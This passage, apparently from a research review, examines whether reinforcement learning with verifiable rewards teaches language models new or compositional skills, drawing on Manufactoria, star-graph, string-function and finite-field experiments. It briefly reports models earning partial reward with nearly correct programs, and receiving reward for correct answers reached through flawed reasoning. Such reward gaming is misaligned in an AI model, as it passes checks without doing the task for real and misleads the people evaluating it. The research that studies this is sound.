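Nearly correct programs are easy to write for HAS. For example, a program that accepts only tapes beginning with BRRR correctly rejects every tape that lacks the pattern, so it passes all of those tests. It can therefore earn a good partial score without solving the main difficulty, which is probably why the dense reward levelled off so soon.

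### Why the rise looks sudden

The model earned some reward during the 450 flat steps. If 0.1% of its programs were correct, it would have produced about 350 correct programs, which GRPO reinforces strongly because they are rare.

A curve of this shape does not require a moment of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the success rate is 0.05% when the binary stage begins, and that each correct program raises the rate by 0.52% of its current value. More successes make the rate grow faster, which produces more successes:

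| Step | Success rate | Correct programs per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.25% | 1.9 |
| 450 | 0.5% | 3.8 |
| 475 | 1% | 7.7 |
| 490 | 2.5% | 19 |

The first doubling takes 250 steps, while the doubling from 2.5% to 5% takes only 5 steps. On a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, the curve looks flat for the first 475 steps and then seems to jump, although the same rule applies throughout.

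A sudden jump is not evidence that a skill is new. The team describes the jump as the point where the model discovers the key strategy, but the same plateau and jump appeared when they trained the model on REGEX problems and on programs that simulate bouncing balls, and the starting model could already solve a few problems of both kinds. The team also reproduced the jump on HAS with a different model, Nemotron-14B, so it does not depend on one family of models.

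The team calls the jump "grokking", a word that Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 for something different. They trained small networks on fixed sets of examples, such as tables of modular arithmetic. The networks soon memorised the training examples but kept failing on unseen ones until much later in training, when accuracy on those rose sharply. The Manufactoria runs also show a sudden rise after a long wait, but the model fails the training problems themselves until the jump, so it has not memorised anything beforehand. The delay comes from the time it takes to find answers that earn a reward.

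*On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory in which such plateaus come from large gaps in difficulty between training problems.

### Shortening the wait

To make the jump come sooner, the team tried experience replay. They stored the model's correct answers, and whenever a problem came up again, they included up to three of the latest ones in its rollouts. The jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than it did without replay. The team suspects this is because the stored answers came from older versions of the model.

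The team then added feedback to replay. When the model finished a wrong program, the training system showed it the failed tests and let it continue writing, once per answer. This made the jump happen earlier but made training less stable, and the model often kept its original program after seeing the failures. The team tested feedback only together with replay, so its separate effect is unknown.

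A short warm-up with the dense reward also helps when the starting model succeeds occasionally. On REGEX, 100 warm-up steps made later training with the binary reward faster and steadier. Training too long can undo the gain, though. One REGEX run reached a high success rate, then collapsed as training continued.

Easier problems can take the place of partial credit. The team first trained the model on START, APPEND and EXACT problems, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but the model mastered HAS almost completely after REGEX and stayed at a low success rate after COMPR. The team attributes this to REGEX and HAS both involving pattern matching, whereas COMPR involves interpreting numbers. Because the comparison covers only one pair of families, it cannot rule out that some other difference between them was responsible, but a study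 of a quite different task found the same thing.

### Easier problems that teach the right procedure

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths in star-shaped graphs. The model reads a list of connections and writes the path from the centre to a given tip. The hard graphs have ten branches of ten nodes. A model that accurately followed a randomly chosen branch would be right 10% of the time, but this model never produced a correct path, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not raise its accuracy above zero.

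Three more elaborate methods failed as well. One of them, VinePPO, divides an answer into steps and has the model complete the answer several times from before and after each step. The step's credit is the change in the success rate. If every completion fails, the success rate is always zero, so every step is scored but none gets any credit. Manufactoria's partial credit avoids this problem because it comes from the tests and doesn't depend on the model ever having written a correct program.

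Another method, Progress Rewards, takes the completions from a helper model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, so at least half of the steps earned some credit. The model still learned nothing useful, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers solved the task too differently from the model, so credit for steps that helped them did not help the model.

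The remaining method, which trains for at least one success in several attempts, penalised failures so strongly that training became unstable. All the methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning, did solve graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%, so faulty implementations are an unlikely explanation.

What worked was adding easier graphs to the training set, in equal proportion with the hard ones, and leaving the algorithm alone:

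| Graphs added to the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | The model learns to solve them |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No success; the model often tries two branches and then answers |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No success; the model looks up the answer in the list and never backtracks |
| All three kinds | The model learns to solve them |

In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward stopped rising at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The easy graphs each have a shortcut that fails on a bigger graph. Graphs with five branches of five nodes seem to be enough to make the model follow a branch to its tip without inventing connections, return to the centre and try the next one. Since it is hard to know in advance which problems will have this effect, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available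 level of difficulty.

A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes already solved about 65% of the hard ones, without having earned a reward on any hard graph. It learned a procedure on graphs where it could earn rewards, then applied it to larger ones. Ordinary training on smaller graphs could teach this procedure, which limits what the starting model's score of zero on the hard graphs can show. The study covers one model and one artificial task, and the method needs an easier version of the task that the model solves at least occasionally.

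### Rewards that teach nothing

The experiments so far treat the first reward as the main obstacle. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked at mathematics problems on which models do earn rewards and still don't improve. They defined a hard problem as one that the starting model solves less than 10% of the time. A hard problem counts as unlearnable if the model produces at least one correct rollout during training, yet its success rate is still under 10% at the end, measured on 32 samples. The percentages are shares of the hard problems:

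| Starting model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed, so the rows do not add up to 100%. They acknowledge that the 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and some problems will fall near it.

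Several remedies failed on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. In one run, the researchers used replay to give every problem exactly one correct rollout in each group of eight. The model then improved more slowly on the learnable problems and still did not improve on the unlearnable ones. Looser clipping, removing the KL-divergence penalty, and training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 rollouts each did not help either. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written by a larger model, a quarter of them to unlearnable problems. It improved only on the other problems, so the obstacle is not specific to reinforcement learning.

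The model may fail to learn some problems because its correct answers to them rest on bad reasoning. One problem asks for the volume of the region where |*x* + *y* + *z*| + |*x* + *y* − *z*| ≤ 8 and none of the three coordinates is negative. The model's answer describes a flat square, gives it corners with negative coordinates, calculates its area as 256 and multiplies by an unexplained 1/8 to get 32. That is the correct volume, so the checker rewards the answer, and training reinforces an argument that is useless for any other problem. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning in correct answers, it gave lower marks on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

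They also compared the gradients of correct answers to different problems. Gradients from easy problems point in similar directions, so practice on one helps with the others. Gradients from unlearnable problems don't resemble those from other problems or one another. Even new problems that GPT-5 wrote to be solvable by the same method had quite different gradients. The model learned to solve smaller sub-problems, also written by GPT-5, but this helped little with the original problems.

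Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can do little to fix this. Their most promising lead is further pretraining on selected data. In two models that had received it, difficult problems had more typical gradients, but the researchers did not test whether those models then learned the problems.

A rare success is a more reliable training signal in Manufactoria than in mathematics, because a program that passes every test almost has to contain the right procedure. Outcome rewards may therefore work better on hard coding problems than on hard mathematics problems if the tests are thorough.

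The unlearnable problems also make sudden jumps harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that with longer training, the reward on some of these problems rises sharply while accuracy on the validation problems falls. That looks like memorisation. The jump on HAS is different because the trained model solved 100 problems it had not trained on.

### What partial credit supplies

The curriculum runs suggest that partial credit teaches the model some of the skill, rather than only keeping it searching until it finds a working program by chance. The basic families and COMPR also gave the model practice in writing valid Manufactoria programs, but this did not enable it to learn HAS. The model needed something specific to pattern matching, which it could get from REGEX problems or from passing some of the tests on HAS problems. Each test result carries a little information about what the task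 requires, so a dense reward gives the model information about the solution before it has written a complete program, while a binary reward does not.

PREPEND, the family where staged training failed, shows how much depends on what earns partial credit. A painter can add marks only at the end of the tape, so a factory that puts BR at the front has to rotate the whole tape. One way is to paint a green marker, then B and R, and then move the original marks one by one from the front to the back until the marker comes up. For the tape RR:

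| Step | Tape |
|---|---|
| Start | RR |
| Paint G, B and R at the end | RRGBR |
| Move the first R to the end | RGBRR |
| Move the second R to the end | GBRRR |
| Remove the marker | BRRR |

When the team trained the model on PREPEND with the dense reward, its score rose modestly and then stopped rising, and no program ever passed every test. The team attributes this to the difficulty of the family and the limits of the model. The kind of partial credit available probably matters too. A program that only paints BR at the end is correct for an empty tape and for tapes such as BR or BRBR, where adding BR at either end gives the same result. It can earn a little credit, but improving it takes both a marker and a loop, and a program with only half of that mechanism is unlikely to pass any more tests. A HAS program, by contrast, can improve one mismatch at a time.

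The case for a new skill on HAS therefore rests mainly on the warm-up, after which a model that had failed 12,800 times could occasionally write a correct program. The binary stage is weaker evidence because correct programs were already appearing before its success rate rose sharply, and on the sharpening view, reinforcement learning makes such rare successes common. A defender of that view can reply that the starting model might already have had a success rate of 0.01%, too low to show up reliably in 12,800 samples, and that partial credit only raised it.

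## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine skills it already has?

On the Manufactoria task, it was unclear whether the model had any of the skill before training. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by first teaching a model all the atomic skills a task needs. An atomic skill is a single operation the model can carry out on its own. The paper then tests whether reinforcement learning can teach the model to use several of these skills in one problem. Yuan, Chen and colleagues count a combination the model could not manage before as a new skill, even if its parts are old.

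### Functions with meaningless names

The atomic skills are 25 short Python functions that each change a string, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every character. The prompts give them meaningless names such as `func_2` and `func_14`. The operations are ordinary, but pretraining cannot have taught the model which name goes with which operation.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already fine-tuned. Its first round of training used rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is supervised training on the model's own correct answers:

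1. The team generated 50,000 problems, each with one function and a random string of 3 to 10 characters, and included the function's code in the prompt.
2. The model answered each problem ten times. The team dropped the problems it always got right and kept the correct answers to the rest.
3. They deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The model now had to remember what each function does.

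The team then ran reinforcement learning with a binary reward and the code still hidden. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem and skipped problems where all 16 were right or all were wrong. They trained one copy of the model on single functions, another on nested pairs and a third on an even mix. All of this training drew on one set of functions, and the test problems combined functions from a second set, which the model had learned one by one but which were not used in reinforcement learning.

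### One problem, worked from the inside out

Take `func_14(func_2("htoek"))`. Python evaluates the inner call first:

1. `func_2` removes the vowels, which turns "htoek" into "htk".
2. `func_14` doubles every character, which turns "htk" into "hhttkk".

Applying `func_10`, which alternates lower and upper case, to the output of the pair makes a problem with three functions, and the answer becomes "hHtTkK". The order of the functions often matters. For example, `func_16` removes adjacent repeats, so doubling each letter of "htk" and then applying `func_16` gives back "htk", while the reverse order gives "hhttkk".

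The paper shows three models' answers to the three-function problem. The model that had learned only the separate functions changed only the case of the letters and answered "hToEk". The model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions removed the vowels and changed the case but did not double the letters, so it answered "hTk". The model trained on pairs of functions reached "hHtTkK" after working through the same steps several times.

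### Practice on pairs extends to longer chains

Training on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy on held-out pairs stayed below 25%, and on problems with three to six functions it was close to zero. When the training set included pairs, either alone or mixed with single functions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, even though the model had never practised on more than two at once.

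The team had Gemini-2.5-Pro sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, and more than 35% misread it. Training on single functions did little to change this pattern. After training on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, 28.1% were correct, and 55% had the right structure but a mistake inside one of the functions. The sorting rule counts such mistakes only when the structure is right, so the 55% does not mean that the model got worse at single functions.

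Some of the problems are easier than they look because a function can leave its input unchanged. Reversing the order of words does nothing to a single word, removing everything except letters does nothing to a string of letters, and removing adjacent repeats rarely changes a random string. If the functions are drawn evenly, 23% of pairs contain at least one of these three, so a model that ignores part of a problem will sometimes be right by accident. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which reuses the task, drops functions that leave most inputs unchanged or duplicate another function. This flaw cannot explain the difference between the models, because they faced the same test problems, but some of the 30% on "three functions" probably comes from problems where only two of the functions affect the answer.

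A larger uncertainty is what the model could do before the first round of training. Llama's pretraining data included a lot of Python, so it may well have been able to work through nested calls when the code was in the prompt. Two passes through 116,000 single-function examples could then have taught it to expect one function per problem. In that case, reinforcement learning on pairs partly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

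Several later studies support the practical lesson that training problems have to require combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Yuan and his co-authors use this point to explain why, in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved isolated mathematical skills but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combine them. Other results fit less well. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the string functions, reports that a function left out of reinforcement learning becomes usable in combinations only when the training includes combinations that contain it.

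### The same problems with supervised training

The team also tested whether practice on two-function problems was enough without reinforcement learning. They applied RFT to the same problems in repeated rounds. In each round, the model answered the problems, the team fine-tuned it on its correct answers, and the fine-tuned model answered them again in the next round. Accuracy on three-function problems rose by less than one percentage point, and the types of error barely changed.

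Both methods learn from the model's own answers, but RFT discards the wrong ones, while reinforcement learning also makes them less probable. When most wrong answers share a habit, such as stopping after one function, each of them then trains the model against that habit. Correct answers alone are a poorer guide because some come from problems where one function leaves its input unchanged, so an answer that ignores the nesting is still marked correct. Reinforcement learning also samples new answers after every update, whereas RFT does so only once per round.

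The comparison does not show that supervised training in general fails to teach models to combine skills. A program could write perfect step-by-step solutions to any of these problems, and training on those would be a much stronger baseline than training on the model's own early attempts. The two runs also differed in learning rate and batch size. Still, the contrast appears elsewhere. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found that, in a symbol-rewriting task, RFT improved early and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested Llama-3.2-1B on questions that take several linked steps. The model scored 10.46% in the zero-shot test after supervised training on combined questions, but 36.93%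 when it first learned the separate skills by supervised training and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning.

### Transfer to a number puzzle

If the model has learned something general about combining steps, that ability should help on a different task. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the number game Countdown. The smallest puzzles use two numbers. In a three-number puzzle, the goal might be to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18, and the answer is 95 + 18 − 14.

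Some of the models learned the atomic skills of Countdown in the first round of training, along with the string functions. None of them did any reinforcement learning on Countdown. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each of 128 puzzles:

| Supervised training | Reinforcement learning on strings | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Fails completely | Fails completely |
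| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17% | Near zero |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20% | Near zero |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% | About 6% |

Practice on pairs of string functions doubled the score on three-number puzzles, while practice on single functions added only three points. The gain therefore depends on practicing combined problems. It also depends on the model knowing the basic moves of the second task, as the first row shows.

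A general habit, such as carrying an intermediate result into the next step or not stopping after the first step, would explain the gain on Countdown better than skill at reading nested function calls. Countdown has no such calls, so that skill can't be what carried over. The model also has to search for an order of steps that works in Countdown, whereas the expression in a string problem fixes the order. The three-number result also fits the sharpening view, because the model already solved those puzzles 17% of the time. The four-number result is more interesting, but the gain there is small.

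### Why the gap narrows on easy problems and widens on hard ones

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with trained models when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues find the same on problems with one or two functions, but on harder problems the trained model's lead grows with more attempts. With five functions, it leads by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024.

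"From f(x) and g(x) to f ..." concludes that earlier studies tested models on problems that the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, which gave the model little reason to learn anything new during reinforcement learning. The paper also argues that averaging results over easy and hard problems can hide a new skill, an effect it calls the "reranking illusion".

The widening gap itself needs careful interpretation. If training raises the success rate on a problem from *p* to *q*, the gap after *k* attempts is

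(1 − *p*)^*k* − (1 − *q*)^*k*

For rates below about 50%, this gap first grows with *k*, reaches a peak and then shrinks towards zero. On an easy problem, the peak comes almost at once. If training raises the rate from 30% to 70%, the gap is 40 points at one attempt and 6 at eight. On a hard problem, the peak can lie beyond any number of attempts that researchers would normally make. Here is a problem whose success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%:

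| Attempts | Before training | After training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 128 | 1.3% | 12.0% | 10.7 |
| 1,024 | 9.7% | 64.1% | 54.4 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | almost 100% | 36.8 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 0.7 |

The gap between the trained and untrained models widens steadily up to 1,024 attempts, even though training has only made a rare success ten times more common. So the gap would also widen on hard enough problems if the sharpening view were correct. Yuan and his co-authors chose a limit of about 1,000 attempts for practical reasons, since almost any model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts.

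The paper describes the starting model's pass@k on the hard problems as near zero. If so, the trained model solves roughly a quarter of the five-function problems within 1,024 attempts, while its accuracy at one attempt is only about 4%. Its successes must then be concentrated in that quarter, where about one attempt in six succeeds. That is a large improvement over almost no successes in a thousand attempts, but it is still not reliable.

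### What happens when each step becomes more reliable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simple explanation of how training could open up problems that a model had never solved. (This is a different group from the one behind ScaleLogic.) If a problem needs *n* steps, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of solving it is the product of the chances for each step:

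*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Small improvements in each step therefore multiply. The last column gives the number of attempts needed for an even chance of solving the eight-step problem at least once:

| Success rate of each step | Five steps | Eight steps | Attempts for an even chance on eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 0.007% | about 10,600 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 5.8% | 12 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 43.0% | 2 |
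| 95% | 77.4% | 66.3% | 1 |

When the success rate on each of the eight steps rises from 70% to 95%, the success rate on the whole chain rises from about 6% to about 66%.

The same arithmetic suggests training on the single steps rather than the whole chain. If a model succeeds at each of five steps 30% of the time, it completes the chain 0.24% of the time, so 98% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer and GRPO learns nothing from them. On the single steps, only 6% of groups contain no correct answer. A model can improve quickly on the steps and become able to solve the chain without ever being rewarded on it.

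To test this, the team generated problems in four invented notations. One is loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine. A state is three letters, and the model combines two states by adding the letters position by position, with A as 0 and Z as 25, wrapping from Z back to A. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. Adding C,A,A to that gives D,D,B and makes a two-step problem. The other notations involve coded journeys forwards and backwards, knitting instructions that cancel one another, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

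The training set had 12,800 single-step problems, while the 800 test problems needed two to five steps. The team trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters for 100 steps of GRPO.

They then took the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of these had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average rate on that group was about 60%. That change is too large to be sampling noise. Accuracy fell with the number of steps roughly as the formula predicts. On individual problems, the product of the step success rates correlated with the success rate of the whole chain (coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96).

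These correlations support the account but do not prove it. A coefficient of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and a high coefficient shows that two quantities rise together, not that they are equal. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. The average training reward on single steps started near zero and climbed sharply within 100 training steps, and a short run like this can mostly teach a model to present its answers in the required form. Better formatting would raise the scores for both steps and chains, so the correlation cannot rule this out.

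Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had already mastered, even as they improved greatly on steps they had been bad at. Qwen models lost little. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the training objective, which rewards the average over all problems and so allows a loss on a few if the others gain more. These losses also multiply when steps are chained together.

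### How the arithmetic supports both sides

Wang and his co-authors think reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. They define a capability as being able to solve a given problem, and say a model lacks it if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. By this standard, a chain of steps that goes from 0 successes in 128 attempts to a 60% success rate is a new capability, regardless of any change in the separate steps. Users would probably agree, since a model that succeeds once in 400 tries is of no use to them.

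A defender of the sharpening view can accept all these numbers and still argue that training only made an existing output more common. The model could already do each step, so the correct chain was already among its possible outputs, with a probability equal to the product of the steps' probabilities. Also, 128 attempts can miss a chain that the model is able to produce. The paper's own example, five steps at 30% each, has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so a larger sample would usually have moved it out of the "unsolvable" group. The team acknowledges that reinforcement learning may add no new knowledge.

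At first, this reply does not seem to explain the string-function results. With 90% accuracy on single functions, the formula predicts 73% on three functions combined, but the model that had practised only single functions scored close to zero. Its steps were reliable, but it lacked something else, which Yuan and colleagues would call the skill of combining.

But combining can also be treated as a step with its own success rate. Suppose that each function succeeds 90% of the time and that each link, where the model has to pass one function's output to the next, succeeds at a separate rate. Two link rates, chosen here to fit, come close to the reported scores:

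| Functions | Reported, no practice on pairs | Calculated, links at 25% | Reported, after practice on pairs | Calculated, links at 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 25% | 20% | – | 51% |
| 3 | About 5% | 5% | About 30% | 29% |
| 4 | About 1% | 1% | 15% | 16% |

A good fit is easy to get with so few rounded figures, and this one fails at five functions, where the calculation gives 9% and the reported lead is 4 points. Still, the calculation shows that the sharpening view can also explain this result. On that view, the model already linked functions about a quarter of the time, training on pairs often rewarded it for doing so, and linking became common enough to continue in longer chains.

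The reply works only if the link has some chance of occurring before training starts. If that chance is zero, the chance of getting every step right is also zero, however reliable the other steps become, so reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. That may be why the model in *Select and Improve* needed some short chains in its fine-tuning.

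## When does reinforcement learning fail to teach combinations?

Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pairs of string functions, and it then solved longer chains. Other teams have since taught models every part of a task, used reinforcement learning to train them on the whole task, and seen no improvement. *Select and Improve* reports one such failure and describes it as in tension with Yuan's result.

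### Chained problems with renamed numbers

The experiment uses arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 (a finite field), with results wrapping round after 10, so that 7 + 5 = 1. Each prompt randomly renames the numbers, so the model can't rely on sums it memorised in pretraining. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of steps to a known number. In an inversion problem, it gets the steps and the result and has to recover the starting number.

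A composition problem chains several of these. In one example, e1 stands for 0, e0 for 1 and e4 for 5:

1. An unknown number multiplied by e4 gives e4. Since 5 × 1 = 5, the number is 1, or e0.
2. Another unknown number plus the answer to part 1 gives e0. Since 0 + 1 = 1, the number is 0, or e1.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions. One version of this data had only ordinary evaluation and inversion problems of two to five steps. The other also had two-part compositions with one step in each part. They then ran GRPO with groups of eight on compositions of three to five parts. The model fine-tuned on data that included two-part compositions improved substantially on these longer ones, and the other did not improve.

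The model that failed could already carry a result through five steps of one problem, so it lacked something narrower than a general ability to chain steps. It may have lacked only the habit of using the answer to one part as a number in the next.

The paper's main experiment shows a similar limit with methods of solution. A model can work forwards through the steps, which suits evaluation, or backwards from the result, which suits inversion. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but the unsuitable one requires setting up and solving an equation. The team fine-tuned models on solutions of one type or both, then ran reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on such problems before and after:

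| Solutions in the supervised data | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model with both methods learned to match the method to the problem, but the models with one method never learned the other. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning selects among methods the model already has and extends them to harder problems.

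The scores around 11% are close to chance, since guessing among eleven symbols succeeds 9.1% of the time. At a success rate of 10.7%, about 60% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, so these models received plenty of rewards. But most of the rewarded answers were probably lucky guesses, which share no procedure that training could reinforce. The same guessing rate applies to the composition problems, so a lack of rewards is unlikely to explain that failure either.

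### Two measurements and three regimes

Qu proposes measuring a model in two ways before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces at least one complete correct solution within the largest number of samples the researcher can draw. Primitive coverage is the model's lowest success rate on any single part of the solution. To test each part, the researcher supplies the correct intermediate state, names the next operation and records how often the model carries it out. Qu uses the lowest rate because one unreliable part can block the whole solution.

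The two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Full solutions | Separate parts | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Available | Reliable | Large gains at pass@1, small ones at large *k* |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Gains at both if some solutions earn a reward, otherwise none |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | Unreliable | Little, until other training supplies the missing parts |

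A model that solves the whole problem but fails the parts is probably using a shortcut or a different method from the one the researcher assumed. The boundaries between regimes are gradual, and Qu does not yet have a principled way to set them.

Qu tested the scheme on strings of five digits with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. Applying G to 48213 gives 78213, and applying F to that gives 82137. Each test problem applies F and G two to four times in total, using each at least once. The checker accepts a solution only if the answer and every intermediate string are correct, so guessing the answer is not enough.

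Three small models first learned F alone or both operations, by supervised training. Some copies then trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. Qu tested each copy on 150 new problems with 64 samples each and applied the same 150 updates of GRPO, three times. The table gives pass@1 before and after, in per cent:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
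| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The fourth row matters most. Before reinforcement learning, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly when tested separately, but none solved a mixed problem in 9,600 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still solved none, but Gemma solved nearly half.

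Qu then found in Gemma's training logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples before training. If it solved each of the six once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the test problems would contain no success about 64% of the time, so a score of zero is unsurprising. The same count for the two Qwen models would make the explanation more convincing.

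The third row raises a doubt about the second measurement. Those models had seen G only inside mixed problems and scored about zero on G alone, yet they used it correctly in some full solutions and improved with training. Qwen2.5 finished higher in the third row than in the fifth, where it had mastered both parts. Its pass@64 before reinforcement learning was similar in the two rows, at 9.3% and 7.3%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the parts predicts anything that full-solution support does not.

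### Practising the parts or practising the whole

Qu's reinforcement learning runs always used mixed problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares training on mixed problems with training on single operations. The tasks involve data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from 0, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. In a combined problem, it would then also have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

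The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each kind of problem, with the same number of steps and a binary reward, and tested both on larger problems than they had practised. There were three levels of difficulty:

| Combined task | After practice on single operations | After practice on combined problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated insertion | Marginal gains | Clear gains |
| Insertion and deletion mixed | Little or no gain | Clear gains |
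| Results from separate branches, merged later | Close to zero on larger problems | Much better, but falling sharply with size |

Practice on combined problems also maintained or improved accuracy on single operations, so the benefit goes mostly from combined problems to single operations. The researchers call this the decomposed-to-composed asymmetry. It also appeared in an OLMo and a Llama model on the middle task, and in a pilot study where models had to call one or several software tools. One advantage of combined problems is that each contains several operations, so a training step on them gives more practice.

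The paper explains the asymmetry with a bound on errors. If ε is the model's error rate on single operations, measured on the situations it practised, the chance of failing a whole chain is at most *C* × ε. Each situation's probability is summed over every step of the chain and divided by its probability in the single-operation practice, and *C* is the largest of these ratios.

If practice covers the situations in the same proportions as the chains, *C* equals the number of steps. With a 1% error rate in practice, at most 10% of ten-step chains then fail. If one kind of situation is ten times as common in those chains as in practice, *C* is 100 and the bound permits even a 100% failure rate. Switching from insertion to deletion, or merging two branches, creates such situations. Conversely, the first step of a chain is a single operation, so if a mistake there always ruins the final answer,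 a model that rarely fails chains must also rarely fail first steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues found that models became able to solve chains after training only on single steps, but their models were often unreliable at those steps to begin with. On the branching task, every model was already close to perfect on single operations, so more practice could improve them little. This difference may explain why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other.

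Kong and colleagues measured the same gap on Yuan's string functions. They fine-tuned a model on three-function problems, then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function problems, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time. Accuracy on new four-function problems was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after training on single functions, and 42.6% after training on three-function problems.

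The researchers think the two kinds of training do different jobs. Supervised examples show the model how each function works, but always in the same combinations, so the model doesn't learn to use it in others. Reinforcement learning then makes the model try new combinations and rewards those that work. When they removed four functions from the supervised data but kept them in reinforcement learning, final accuracy on new three-function problems fell from 55% to 36%, while accuracy on familiar ones barely changed. The best results came when the supervised data covered every function and the reinforcement learning problems used none of the same combinations.

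### When a correct final answer teaches the right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse the problem mathematically. In their simplified model, a language model has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step. Training changes only how often it makes each choice. For each skill and step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

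ρ = (chance of a correct final answer if the model chooses this skill) / (chance if it chooses a different one)

Training makes the choice more common if ρ is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. The main condition is that, at every step, ρ is clearly above 1 for the right skill and below 1 for every wrong skill. Each right step must therefore make a correct final answer noticeably more likely, even while the model still gets other steps wrong. Training then finds the right sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length.

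A small example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the model chooses A or B at each of two steps. A followed by A is always right, B followed by B is right half the time, and a mixture is always wrong. If the model chooses A with probability *p*, then choosing A at one step succeeds with probability *p*, and choosing B succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2. These are equal when *p* is one third:

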